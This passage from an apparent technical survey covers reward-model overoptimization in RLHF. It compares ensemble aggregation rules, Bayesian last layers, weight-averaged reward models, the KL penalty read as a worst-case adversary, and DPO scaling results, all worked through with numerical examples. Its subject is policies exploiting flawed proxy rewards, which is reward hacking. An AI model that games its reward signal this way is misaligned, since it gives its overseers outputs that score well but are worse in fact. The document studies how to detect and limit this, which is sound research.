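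Sharing a backbone makes the ensemble members alike. If the backbone's representation were fixed, the training loss for each head would be convex, and all the heads would move toward nearly the same weights. They stay different because training is limited and the comparisons leave some directions in the representation unconstrained. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, nevertheless relied on different starting weights to produce enough variety. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three heads, then trained a policy of the same size with PPO for 15 epochs, using the lowest of the three scores as the reward. A 6.7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward.

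With a single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell. The three-headed model did better and reached about the same gold reward as three separate models. The separate models needed nine passes through the comparisons in total, three each, while the shared model needed one. The result shows that multiple heads can be enough, but Ahmed and colleagues tested only one instruction dataset and one family of models, averaging over three seeds, so it may not hold generally.

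Ahmed and colleagues cite some evidence against it, a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving. In that study, separate heads on a shared backbone gave better-calibrated probabilities for summaries, but their disagreement was only weakly related to the model's errors. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the open-ended questions in their own data make uncertainty easier to detect. They also misread earlier work when choosing to use three members. They say it found no gain from a fourth or fifth, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports a noticeable gap between three members and four, and little between four and five. In their own tests, though, they also found that three heads might be the best number.

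LoRA members can be too similar as well. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that randomly initialized adapters gave poor estimates of uncertainty, and added a training term that pushes them apart. They stack all members' A matrices into one tall matrix and reward a high nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, relative to its overall size. For two members whose A matrices are single rows of length 1, this ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular. The term therefore favors members that respond to different directions of the backbone's representation.

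This makes the members' weights differ, but their errors may still be similar. For example, two adapters can depend on different directions and both overrate long answers. The method also applies the preference loss to the average of the members' scores, so a member need not fit the comparisons on its own. That makes the spread between members harder to interpret as a range of plausible reward functions.

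A Bayesian last layer goes further and replaces the sample of heads with a formula. Call the 4,096 numbers that reach the head φ. With the backbone frozen, the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression. Statisticians have a standard approximation for its posterior, a normal distribution whose covariance matrix Σ satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = Σ₀⁻¹ + Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ

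Here Σ₀ is the covariance before any data, d_i is the difference between the φ of the two responses in comparison i, and p_i is the predicted chance of the recorded choice. The variance of a response's score is φᵀΣφ. Suppose φ has two entries, each weight starts with variance 1, and 100 comparisons with p_i = 0.5 differ by 1 in the first entry and never in the second. The first weight's variance shrinks to 1/26, while the second's stays at 1. The score's standard deviation is then 0.78 for a response with φ = (4, 0) and 4 for one with φ = (0, 4). The uncertainty grows as responses move in directions not covered by the comparisons, as a developer would want. Ahmed and colleagues mention concurrent work by Xiaoying Zhang and others that uses a scheme like this. The method cannot detect problems in φ itself. If the backbone gives a hack and a good answer the same representation, they get the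 same score and the same variance.

### Rules for combining the scores

Given scores r_1, …, r_k from k reward models for one response, let m be their mean and s² their variance, the average of (r_i − m)². The common rules are:

- the mean, m
- the median, the middle score
- the minimum, which is worst-case optimization or WCO
- the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, m − c·s
- the mean minus λ times the variance, m − λs², which is uncertainty-weighted optimization or UWO

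The earlier example has an ordinary answer, a better answer and a strange answer whose true reward is 0. Five reward models all give the ordinary answer 1 point and the better answer 2, but they give the strange answer 6, 6, 5, −2 and −3. The mean score for the strange answer is 2.4 and the variance is 16.24, so UWO with λ = 0.5 gives 2.4 − 8.12 = −5.72. The table also shows how often the best policy under a KL penalty would produce the strange answer, which the reference policy gives once in 1,000 draws.

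| rule | score of the strange answer | its probability at β = 0.5 | its probability at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first model alone | 6 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| median | 5 | 0.646 | 1.000 |
| mean | 2.4 | 0.010 | 0.968 |
| mean minus standard deviation (c = 1) | −1.63 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| minimum (WCO) | −3 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| UWO, λ = 0.5 | −5.72 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

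The mean still ranks the strange answer above the better one, 2.4 to 2, even though it looks safe at β = 0.5. Any method that optimizes hard enough will find the strange answer, whether by lowering β or by raising n in best-of-n. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of independent errors by a factor of 2.2, but it does not penalize disagreement. Five models that all give 2.4 produce the same reward as five that give 6, 6, 5, −2 and −3. One model's error also raises the mean by a fifth of its size, and training pushes the policy toward responses with large errors of this kind. If four models give a response 0 and the fifth gives it 60, the mean is 12.

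One or two outliers among five models have little effect on the median, but three wrong models can determine it, as they do here. The minimum is too high only if every member overrates the response. However, a single member that underrates a good answer lowers its score, and a larger ensemble is more likely to contain such a member. If the members' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation s, the minimum of three lies on average 0.85s below the true value, the minimum of five 1.16s below and the minimum of ten 1.54s below. Lowering every response's score by the same amount would not change their order, but the minimum penalizes unusual good answers more.

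UWO can score a response below every member's score. With five members, the lowest score is never more than two standard deviations below the mean, so at λ = 0.5 this always happens when the standard deviation exceeds 4, as it does in the example, where it is 4.03. The resulting score of −5.72 is harmless for a strange answer that is truly worth 0, but a brilliant answer with the same member scores would also get −5.72.

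The variance also scales differently from the other statistics. Doubling every model's scores doubles the mean, the minimum and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, which would take the strange answer's UWO score from −5.72 to −27.68. A value of λ chosen for one set of reward models therefore doesn't carry over to another with a different scale. At λ = 0.5, UWO penalizes an answer less than subtracting one standard deviation would when the standard deviation is below 2, and more when it is above 2.

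*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* finds that most reasonable values of λ work about equally well. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which compared several reward-modelling methods, used five reward models and chose λ from 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. In the example, these values give the strange answer scores of −5.72, 0.78 and 2.24. The strange answer still outscores the better one at 0.01, as it does at any λ below 0.025, so this fifty-fold range includes settings with almost no caution.

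Implementations also differ in how they combine the members' scores. Zhai and colleagues subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, measured relative to its average over all responses seen so far, so a response on which the members disagree less than usual earns a small bonus. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation performed similarly. Ahmed and colleagues chose the minimum because it was simpler and, in their reading of earlier work, no worse than a variance penalty.

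All these rules can lower an inflated score only when the reward models disagree. If all five models score the strange answer 6, the mean, median and minimum are 6, the variance is 0, and every rule returns 6. With this shared error, the policy at β = 0.5 would give the strange answer 93% of the time, as it would with one reward model.

### The arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores

A reward model trained on comparisons only learns how responses to the same prompt compare, so the arbitrary zero point of its scale can differ from prompt to prompt. This is harmless with one reward model, but in an ensemble each member can have its own offset for each prompt.

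Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum and the median meaningless. The table shows three reward models scoring two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. Models 1 and 2 score A one point higher than B, and model 3 scores B three points higher than A. The last two rows add 10 to both of model 3's scores, which leaves the difference between them unchanged.

| | model 1 | model 2 | model 3 | mean | minimum | UWO, λ = 0.5 |
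|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.67 | −2 | −1.11 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| A, model 3 plus 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.00 | 2 | 0.00 |
| B, model 3 plus 10 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 4.33 | 1 | −6.78 |

Before the shift, the minimum ranks B higher because model 3 gives A a low score. After it, model 3's scores are too high to be the minimum for either response, and A wins. UWO also switches from B to A, because the offset increases the variance of the two responses' scores by different amounts. The mean is the least cautious of these rules, but it is the only one whose ranking the offset can't change. It ranks B higher by a third of a point both times, since the offset adds the same amount to both means.

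The usual correction, from Eisenstein and colleagues, adds a small term to the loss for each comparison:

loss = −log P(y⁺ preferred) + η · ( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )²

with y⁺ the preferred response to prompt x, y⁻ the rejected one, and η a small positive number. The new term pulls the two scores toward a sum of zero. A model that would prefer y⁺ by one point now tends to give the pair 0.5 and −0.5, instead of 7.5 and 6.5 or any other pair with the same gap. The gap itself need not change, because the two scores can move together. Members trained this way have comparable zeros at least on prompts like those in the training data.

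Shifting all of a model's scores by one constant, as Ouyang and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem, because the offset can differ from prompt to prompt. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, don't have the problem. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes no correction, but its cautious rules still worked, possibly because members that start from the same pretrained model and are trained on the same data end up with similar offsets.

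### What five models leave out of the posterior

Even with its offsets corrected, an ensemble of five is a small and biased sample of the posterior over reward functions. Suppose that a tenth of the posterior consists of reward functions that give some response a very low score. Five independent draws would include none of them 59% of the time, or 95% of the time if the share were a hundredth. The minimum of five scores is therefore far from the worst case that the data allow. The members are also not true draws, because nothing in the training procedure makes a reward function appear in proportion to its posterior probability.

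Responses far from the training data are a bigger problem. A true posterior with a sensible prior becomes less certain as responses move away from the comparisons, as in the last-layer example. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles of neural networks don't do this reliably. The ensembles' uncertainty estimates are good near the decision boundary, where the members' predicted preference is close to 50%, but too confident far from the training data. Training a policy moves its responses away from that data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

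Eisenstein and colleagues warn that other uncertainty estimates that ignore distance may share the flaw, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and which Jaques and colleagues used in their 2019 chatbot. They recommend looking at methods that explicitly represent the shift away from the preference data. One of the works they cite uses Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty depends on how far a new case lies from the cases already seen.

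A posterior would also have to cover the ways reward functions can differ. An ensemble whose members share a pretrained model covers only functions that are easy to reach from that model's representation. Varying the pretraining seed widens the range, though the members still have the same architecture and learn from the same kind of text.

Some errors would remain even with a perfect posterior over reward functions, because the posterior describes uncertainty about the judgments in the data. If labelers consistently choose confident-sounding answers over correct ones, more comparisons concentrate the posterior on reward functions that favor confidence. Disagreement between models trained on the same labels would not reveal this error.

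### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

Running several reward models on every response takes a lot of compute, and one line of work avoids this by merging the models. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained language model, then average their corresponding weights to get a single reward model. The developer still has to fine-tune every model, but scoring a response takes no more compute than with one model.

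Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually fails, because networks can represent the same function with very different weights. It works for these reward models because they start from the same pretraining and their weights don't move far from it. Ramé and colleagues found, for pairs of reward models, that a weighted average of the two models' weights is at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies. The models must still differ for averaging to help, so the team varied the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout probability, which is the share of the network that training switches off at random. They also started the models from different checkpoints of the earlier supervised fine-tuning, a method they call Baklava.

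On summarization, a policy trained against the weight-averaged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, according to an automated judge. Averaging more models, up to ten, improved the policy and delayed its decline. Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging handles mislabelled comparisons better than score averaging because each run memorizes wrong labels in its own way. Averaging the weights weakens what the runs don't share, while averaging the scores keeps the memorized errors.

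The merged model gives no sign of disagreement among the members. When fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, scores change almost in proportion to the weights, so the merged model's score is close to the mean of the members' scores. For the strange answer, this would be about 2.4, which doesn't reveal the −2 and −3. The cautious rules can't be applied to a single score, so WARM is only a version of the mean that takes less compute and may work better. A developer could keep the original models and measure the spread of their scores, but would then have to run all of them again.

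Fu and Xue (2026) also merge models this way in *UMM-RM*. They copy parts of one fine-tuned model eight times, train the copies as specialists within a single reward model, and merge them with weights learned from 1,000 comparisons. On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the versions trained with four or six specialists active at a time generally kept the gold reward higher during PPO than a three-model WARM or ensembles of four separate models combined by the mean, WCO or UWO. The gold reward still fell after its peak. Fu and Xue note that ensembles and averaged models remain vulnerable when their members share biases. This objection also applies to their own specialists, which all begin as copies of one model and learn from the same comparisons.

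## How the two kinds of caution are related, and where they part

Training with a KL penalty and training with a reward-model ensemble both amount to training against an imagined adversary who lowers the rewards within certain limits. Those limits depend on the reference policy for the KL penalty, and on how widely the members' scores vary for the ensemble.

### The KL penalty as a worst case

Fix a prompt, and let an adversary replace the proxy reward r with some other reward r′ to make the policy score badly. The adversary may choose only rewards that satisfy

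β · log E_ref[ exp( (r − r′)/β ) ] ≤ 0

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. Write h = r − r′ for the amount the adversary cuts from each response's reward. For any policy π,

E_π[h]/β − KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ log( π_ref · e^(h/β) / π ) ] ≤ log E_ref[ e^(h/β) ] ≤ 0

The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and the second is the limit on the adversary. So the adversary can never cost the policy more than β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The cut h = β log(π/π_ref) costs exactly that much, and it meets the limit because the average of π/π_ref under the reference is 1. It follows that

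E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the lowest E_π[r′] that the limit allows

and the worst reward is r′ = r − β log(π/π_ref). This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan formula, a standard result that expresses a KL divergence as a maximum over functions.

In the earlier example, an ordinary answer, a better answer and a hack had proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 6. At β = 1, the best policy gives them with probabilities 0.683, 0.204 and 0.113. In the worst case, the adversary cuts the better answer's reward by 0.72 and cuts the reward of the hack, whose probability has grown most, by 4.72. In return it has to raise the ordinary answer's reward by 0.28, which leaves every answer with a reward of 1.28. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) calls this equality the indifference condition, because the policy would now earn the same whatever it answered.

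*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) gave the first general proof that a policy trained with any convex penalty, such as KL, is also the best policy for some worst-case reward, chosen by an adversary that is penalized for moving away from the given reward. Earlier work had covered only bonuses for random behaviour. Brekelmans and colleagues then worked out which rewards the adversary can choose and which is the worst. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) works in the other direction, deriving the penalty from a set of uncertain rewards.

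If the true reward is one of the rewards the adversary could have chosen, the policy's true average reward is at least as high as its penalized score. In the example, however, the true reward isn't one of them. The proxy overrates the hack by 6 points and is right about the other two answers, so the average of e^(h/β) at β = 1 is 0.999 + 0.001 × e⁶ = 1.40, which exceeds 1. Errors that only ever overrate always break the limit. A weaker guarantee survives, because the same algebra gives, for any true reward r′,

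E_π[r′] ≥ E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β · log E_ref[ exp( (r − r′)/β ) ]

| | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| penalized score | 1.15 | 1.28 | 2.58 |
| guaranteed true reward | 1.11 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| actual true reward | 1.14 | 1.09 | 0.10 |

The last term of the inequality shows which reward-model errors the KL penalty protects against. If the reward model overrates one response by h points and the reference gives that response with probability p, the term equals β log(1 + p(e^(h/β) − 1)). It stays small until h approaches β log(1/p), then rises by almost one point for each further point of h. That threshold is 6.9β for a response that the reference gives once in 1,000 draws, but only 0.1β for one that it gives nine times in ten, so the penalty offers almost no protection when the reward model overrates the more common response.

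The adversary's limit does not depend on the preference data. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would change the proxy reward but not the limit around it. Changing the reference policy would change the limit, even though it adds no information about the reward.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL limit is "not exactly to the point" when the reward itself is wrong, since training still maximizes the same faulty proxy over a smaller set of policies, and favors correcting the reward first. The duality partly answers this objection by showing that the limit protects against some reward errors, but those errors are chosen without regard to where the proxy is likely to be wrong. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) instead builds its set of possible rewards from the preference data. It adds three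 reward models trained with different seeds to the main one and trades off the policy's performance on the main model against its worst-case performance, with a weight of 0.4.

### A worst case over reward models

The same formula yields the ensemble rules if the adversary works on a different distribution. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, take a single response and let p be the posterior over its score. An adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q over scores, at a price of β per nat of KL divergence from p. The response's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

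r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β · log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ]

The worst Q multiplies the probability of each score r by e^(−r/β) and rescales, just as the best policy under a KL penalty does with e^(r/β). The five ensemble members scored the strange answer 6, 6, 5, −2 and −3, and p gives each score a probability of one fifth. At β = 1, the five values of e^(−r) average 5.50, so the effective reward is −log 5.50, or about −1.70. The worst Q puts 73% of the probability on −3 and 27% on −2, which lowers the average score to −2.73 and incurs a KL penalty of 1.02.

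As β grows, deviating from p becomes too expensive, and the effective reward approaches the mean, 2.4. As β shrinks, it approaches the lowest score, −3, which is WCO. In between, it expands into a series:

r̃ = mean − variance/(2β) + (third cumulant)/(6β²) − …

where the third cumulant measures how lopsided the scores are. If the posterior is a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero, and the formula is UWO with λ = 1/(2β). The scores here are far from normal, and the table compares the exact effective reward with that shortened version.

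| β | exact effective reward | λ = 1/(2β) | UWO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.99 | 0.025 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| 1 | −1.70 | 0.5 | −5.72 |
| 0.5 | −2.26 | 1 | −13.84 |
| 0.05 | −2.92 | 10 | −160 |

The two agree while β is larger than the standard deviation of the scores, which is 4.03. Once β drops below about 1.5, UWO falls below the lowest score in the ensemble, as it did earlier at λ = 0.5, and no weighting of the five members could produce a value that low. Hahami and colleagues show the same effect with ten models, eight of which rate a response highly while two flag it. They still recommend the shortened formula as the default, because a handful of models can't reliably estimate the later terms of the series. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. Their recommendation is safest for a Bayesian last layer, whose posterior is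 normal by construction. In the earlier last-layer example, at β = 1, the response that resembled the training comparisons would lose 0.31 points and the one that did not would lose 8. A KL penalty would treat them alike if their reference probabilities were equal.

The rule λ = 1/(2β) saves developers from guessing λ, but only if two different β's are assumed to be equal. One weights the penalty on the policy for moving away from the reference, and the other weights the penalty on the adversary for moving away from the posterior. Hahami and colleagues write that the two "need not coincide" and equate them for simplicity, so the match is a convention. The rule does fix the problem of scale, because doubling both the rewards and β doubles the effective reward. In practice, though, it can imply a large λ. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 and β = 0.03 for summarization, which would give λ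 = 5 and λ = 17, whereas the values in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* ran from 0.01 to 0.5.

The paper reports no experiments, so it leaves open whether the matched value works better than a tuned one. Hahami and colleagues take UWO's success in earlier work as a sign that scores from real ensembles are roughly symmetric with a single peak. That inference is weak because the later terms of the series hardly matter at a small λ, so UWO would do about as well whatever the shape of the scores.

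Keeping the two weights separate also has a practical advantage. Zhai and colleagues point out that the KL term becomes a bonus when training samples a poor answer that the policy now gives less often than the reference does. The bonus disappears when the answer returns to its reference rate, so it can't cause a runaway increase, but it works against pushing bad answers below that rate. The penalty for disagreement among the reward models doesn't depend on how often the policy gives the answer, and Zhai and colleagues give it its own coefficient.

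### The opposite answer from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule can also turn uncertainty into a bonus. In the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty that Korbak and colleagues proposed, a response with reward r is acceptable with probability e^(r/β), once the rewards have been shifted so that none is above zero. If the reward is uncertain, the natural step is to average that probability over the posterior. Hahami and colleagues show that the effective reward is then

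β · log E_p[ exp(r/β) ]

which is never lower than the mean. Suppose β = 1 and two reward models both give one response −1, while they give another response 0 and −2. The first is acceptable with probability 0.37. The second is acceptable with probability 1 if the first model is right and 0.14 if the second is, or 0.57 on average. The exponential rewards a chance of excellence more than it punishes an equal chance of failure. For a normal posterior, the two formulas are mirror images, one adding variance/(2β) to the mean and the other subtracting it.

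Under the KL optimum at a shared β, each reward model would multiply a response's reference probability by e^(r/β) before rescaling. The optimistic rule uses the arithmetic mean of the members' multipliers, mean aggregation uses the geometric mean, and the cautious rule uses the harmonic mean. For the strange answer at β = 1, these means are 191, 11 and 0.18. In the three-answer example, the policy would then give the strange answer 5.7% of the time under the optimistic rule, 0.35% under mean aggregation and less than 0.01% under the cautious rule.

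The mathematics alone therefore doesn't justify caution. Hahami and colleagues describe the optimistic formula as Bayesian-optimal under that likelihood if robustness is not a concern, but choose the cautious one to prevent reward hacking. Averaging the usual penalized objective over the posterior would instead use the posterior mean reward, because average reward is linear in the reward function.

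The argument for going below the mean comes from what optimization does to errors. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, study learning from a fixed set of data, as reward-model training usually does. They prove that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value loses, compared with the best option, at most the sum of two terms:

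- the smallest value, over all options, of the option's true shortfall from the best plus the amount by which the estimate underrates it
- the largest amount by which the estimate overrates any option

The first term is small if at least one good option has a fairly accurate estimate. The second is small only if no option is overrated by much, which is harder to ensure. Lowering uncertain estimates therefore shrinks the second term but somewhat enlarges the first. Buckman and colleagues add that in most real tasks good policies are rare and the data cover few policies well, so an overrated policy is likely to be bad.

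This argument would be weaker with an exact posterior, because its mean would already account for high scores often being lucky. Picking the answer with the highest mean would then give the best result on average. But five fine-tuned models are a narrow sample of the posterior and are overconfident far from the training data. The best defense of the cautious rule is that it corrects for a posterior developers don't fully trust, or that it reflects a preference for avoiding bad answers over gaining equally good ones.

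### Distance as a crude measure of uncertainty

Buckman and colleagues also compare "proximal" methods, which penalize a policy for leaving the behaviour found in the data, with uncertainty-aware methods, which penalize it for choosing actions whose value the data leave uncertain. They prove that if a method assumes the greatest possible uncertainty about every action, the uncertainty penalty becomes a penalty on distance from the behaviour in the data. They measure distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, but the KL penalty belongs to the same family. They conclude that uncertainty-aware methods are strictly better in principle, because any real estimate of uncertainty can only tighten that assumption.

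The difference between the two becomes clear as data accumulate. When Buckman and colleagues increased the dataset in a small grid world from one recorded step to 200,000, the uncertainty-aware method approached the best possible policy. The proximal method did not, because its penalty remains even when the data describe the environment perfectly. Reducing the penalty as the data grow would help, but they note that a principled schedule needs an estimate of how much has been learned from the data. The rule that the KL budget should grow with log M depends on such an estimate. Buckman and colleagues also conceded that in 2020 nobody could compute a non-trivial uncertainty for neural networks. Ensembles are an attempt to estimate it, with the faults already described.

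*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that distance from the reference policy can be a poor proxy for uncertainty when data are scarce. In its example, with 100 comparisons, the reference policy gives a safe answer 50% of the time, a useless one 49% of the time and each of two rare answers 0.5% of the time. Both possible reward functions give the safe answer 0.5 and the useless one 0, but each gives 1 to a different rare answer and 0 to the other. If all the compared responses come from the reference policy, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears among them. The data then fit both reward functions equally well, and training may return the wrong one.

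With the wrong function and β = 0.1, the KL-penalized policy gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time. Its true average reward is 0.20, lower than the reference policy's 0.26. The best β, about 0.22, raises the average to only 0.42, although always giving the safe answer would yield 0.50. With an ensemble of both functions, the policy would average about 0.50 at β = 0.1, whether the developer combined their scores by the mean or the minimum. The minimum gives both rare answers 0, although each candidate function gives one of them 1. Caution applied to each response separately can thus be more pessimistic than any single reward function the data allow.

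Huang and colleagues propose keeping the reference policy but changing the penalty for moving away from it. A KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so for rewards between 0 and 1 at β = 0.1 it can let a response become up to 22,000 times more likely. Their penalty, the χ² divergence, depends on the ratio itself and limits the increase to roughly elevenfold. They also prove that the χ² divergence limits how much worse a reward model's predictions can get when the policy moves away from the reference. This guarantee requires the reward model's training comparisons to come from the reference policy, and the method still doesn't use disagreement among reward models.

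### Five cases

The following test compares the two methods on the same cases. The reference policy usually gives an ordinary answer, which every reward model correctly scores at 1, and sometimes gives one other answer. The other answer has a reference probability of either 0.001 or 0.3. The five models either all score it at 6 or disagree as before, with scores of 6, 6, 5, −2 and −3. The table shows how often the best policy would give the other answer under the first model's reward with a KL penalty (β = 1), under the effective reward without a KL penalty, and under the effective reward with the same KL penalty.

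| other answer | true reward | KL penalty only | ensemble only | both | which method holds it back, and whether rightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rare and good, models agree | 6 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.13 | KL penalty, wrongly |
| common, models disagree | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.03 | ensemble, rightly |
| rare, models disagree | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | below 0.001 | both, rightly |
| rare, overrated by all | 0 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.13 | KL penalty, rightly |
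| common, overrated by all | 0 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | neither |

The rare good answer and the rare overrated one have the same reference probability and the same five scores, so no rule that uses only this information can treat both correctly. With the KL penalty, the policy's average true reward is 1.65 when the answer is good and 0.87 when it is overrated. Without the penalty, the averages would be 6 and 0, respectively. Which setting is better depends on how often rare, highly rated answers turn out to be good, which is an empirical question.

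Agreement among the models is weaker evidence for a rare answer than for a common one, because ensembles are too confident far from their training data. The KL penalty is therefore most useful where the ensemble is least reliable. But if the developer lowers β to 0.5, the penalized policy gives the rare hack 96% of the time. At that setting, the ensemble still suppresses the hack when the models disagree about it, so a developer may be tempted to rely on the ensemble and relax the KL penalty. Doing so removes the only protection against rare answers that every model overrates.

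The KL penalty does little to stop the policy from overusing a common answer on which the reward models disagree. Raising the answer from 30% to 98% of responses adds only about one nat of KL, far less than the five points of reward it appears to gain. The ensemble pushes the answer well below its reference rate, which would be a mistake if the answer were really worth 6 and the two low scores were noise. Disagreement about common answers should be unusual when labelers compared the reference policy's own responses, and more frequent when they compared another model's.

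How much disagreement an ensemble needs to reject a bad answer depends on how it combines its members' scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) states that WCO protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. The smoother rules need more disagreement. If four models give the bad answer 6 and one correctly gives it 0, the minimum is 0, but the effective reward at β = 1 is 1.60 and the UWO score with λ = 0.5 is 1.92, both higher than the ordinary answer's score of 1.

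The KL penalty's protection depends on the reference policy making bad answers rare. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this is unsafe to assume for advanced systems. A reference trained to predict a trusted person's behaviour has limited evidence about that person, so it assigns some probability to actions the person would never take. They prove that when the reference is a Bayesian predictor of this kind, a KL constraint doesn't reliably control a capable enough policy. Current systems are too weak to show this failure exactly, but they found evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant when they fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning. They propose, so far only in theory, replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

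Neither method prevents over-optimization toward an answer that the reference policy often gives and every reward model overrates. This could happen with padded answers, if the reference policy already pads and every reward model learned from labelers who favored length. A heavier KL penalty slows the increase in such answers but doesn't stop it. Even at β = 10, the policy would give the worthless answer 41% of the time, up from 30% before training.

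## How well the KL penalty limits over-optimization

A KL penalty keeps a policy near its reference, but the most direct experiment on its effect found that it does not reduce over-optimization at a given distance from the reference.

### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran almost all their PPO experiments with β = 0. In one sweep they varied β, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and plotted proxy and gold reward against the KL divergence from the initial policy. Runs at the same divergence had the same gold reward, whatever their β. A penalized run stopped diverging sooner, so its gold reward levelled off at a point that an unpenalized run also passed through. Gao and colleagues compare this to early stopping.

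At the same KL divergence from the reference policy, runs with the KL penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without it. This is expected because the best policy under the penalty has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence. Their gold reward was no higher, so the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. A developer who could see only the proxy reward would be more misled with the penalty than without it, which is why the team left the penalty out of its other experiments.

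If the penalty only decides where training stops, it is useful to the extent that it stops training at the right point. In these experiments the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence, with slope c. The penalized reward is then c·d − β·d², which peaks at d = c/(2β), so the policy stops there. Halving β doubles d and quadruples the divergence. The gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where a and b are the constants of the gold-reward curve for reinforcement learning. The best β is therefore (c/2)·e^(1 − a/b), which a developer can't calculate without measuring the gold reward.

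Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They mostly used default settings for PPO, and their sweep covers one policy size and one reward model size. PPO's own limit on each update, which indirectly slows the drift from the initial policy, seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they do not know why.

Their curve also suggests that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model along the way would make it safer to move the policy the same distance. If k reward models are each used for 1/k of the distance, the constants stay the same, and the distances add up, the final gold reward is d(a − b log d + b log k), which is b·d·log k more than with a single reward model. Four stages would add 1.39·b·d. The team derived this without testing it, and it must fail for large k because the curve is wrong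 over very short distances.

### Direct preference optimization over-optimizes too

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which the reward is β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry model. The prompt term cancels, which leaves a margin for each comparison,

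m = β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) )

with y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, and DPO minimizes log(1 + e^(−m)). The reference policy and β are thus part of the method from the start. To reach a margin of 1, the policy has to raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

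Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this protects DPO from over-optimization. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven values of β. They also tested IPO and SLiC, which use the same margin as DPO but different losses. IPO minimizes (m − 1)², and SLiC minimizes the larger of 0 and 1 − m. In place of the gold reward, they used the share of the models' summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those in the dataset.

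All three methods over-optimized. As β fell and the policies moved further from the reference, the win rate rose and then dropped. Many of the policies that moved furthest performed best after a quarter of an epoch and got worse with further training. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in d did about equally well. At the same settings, the smallest model moved furthest from the reference, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. IPO is the only one of the three methods whose loss rises again when the margin passes 1, so it pulls the policy back after an overshoot.

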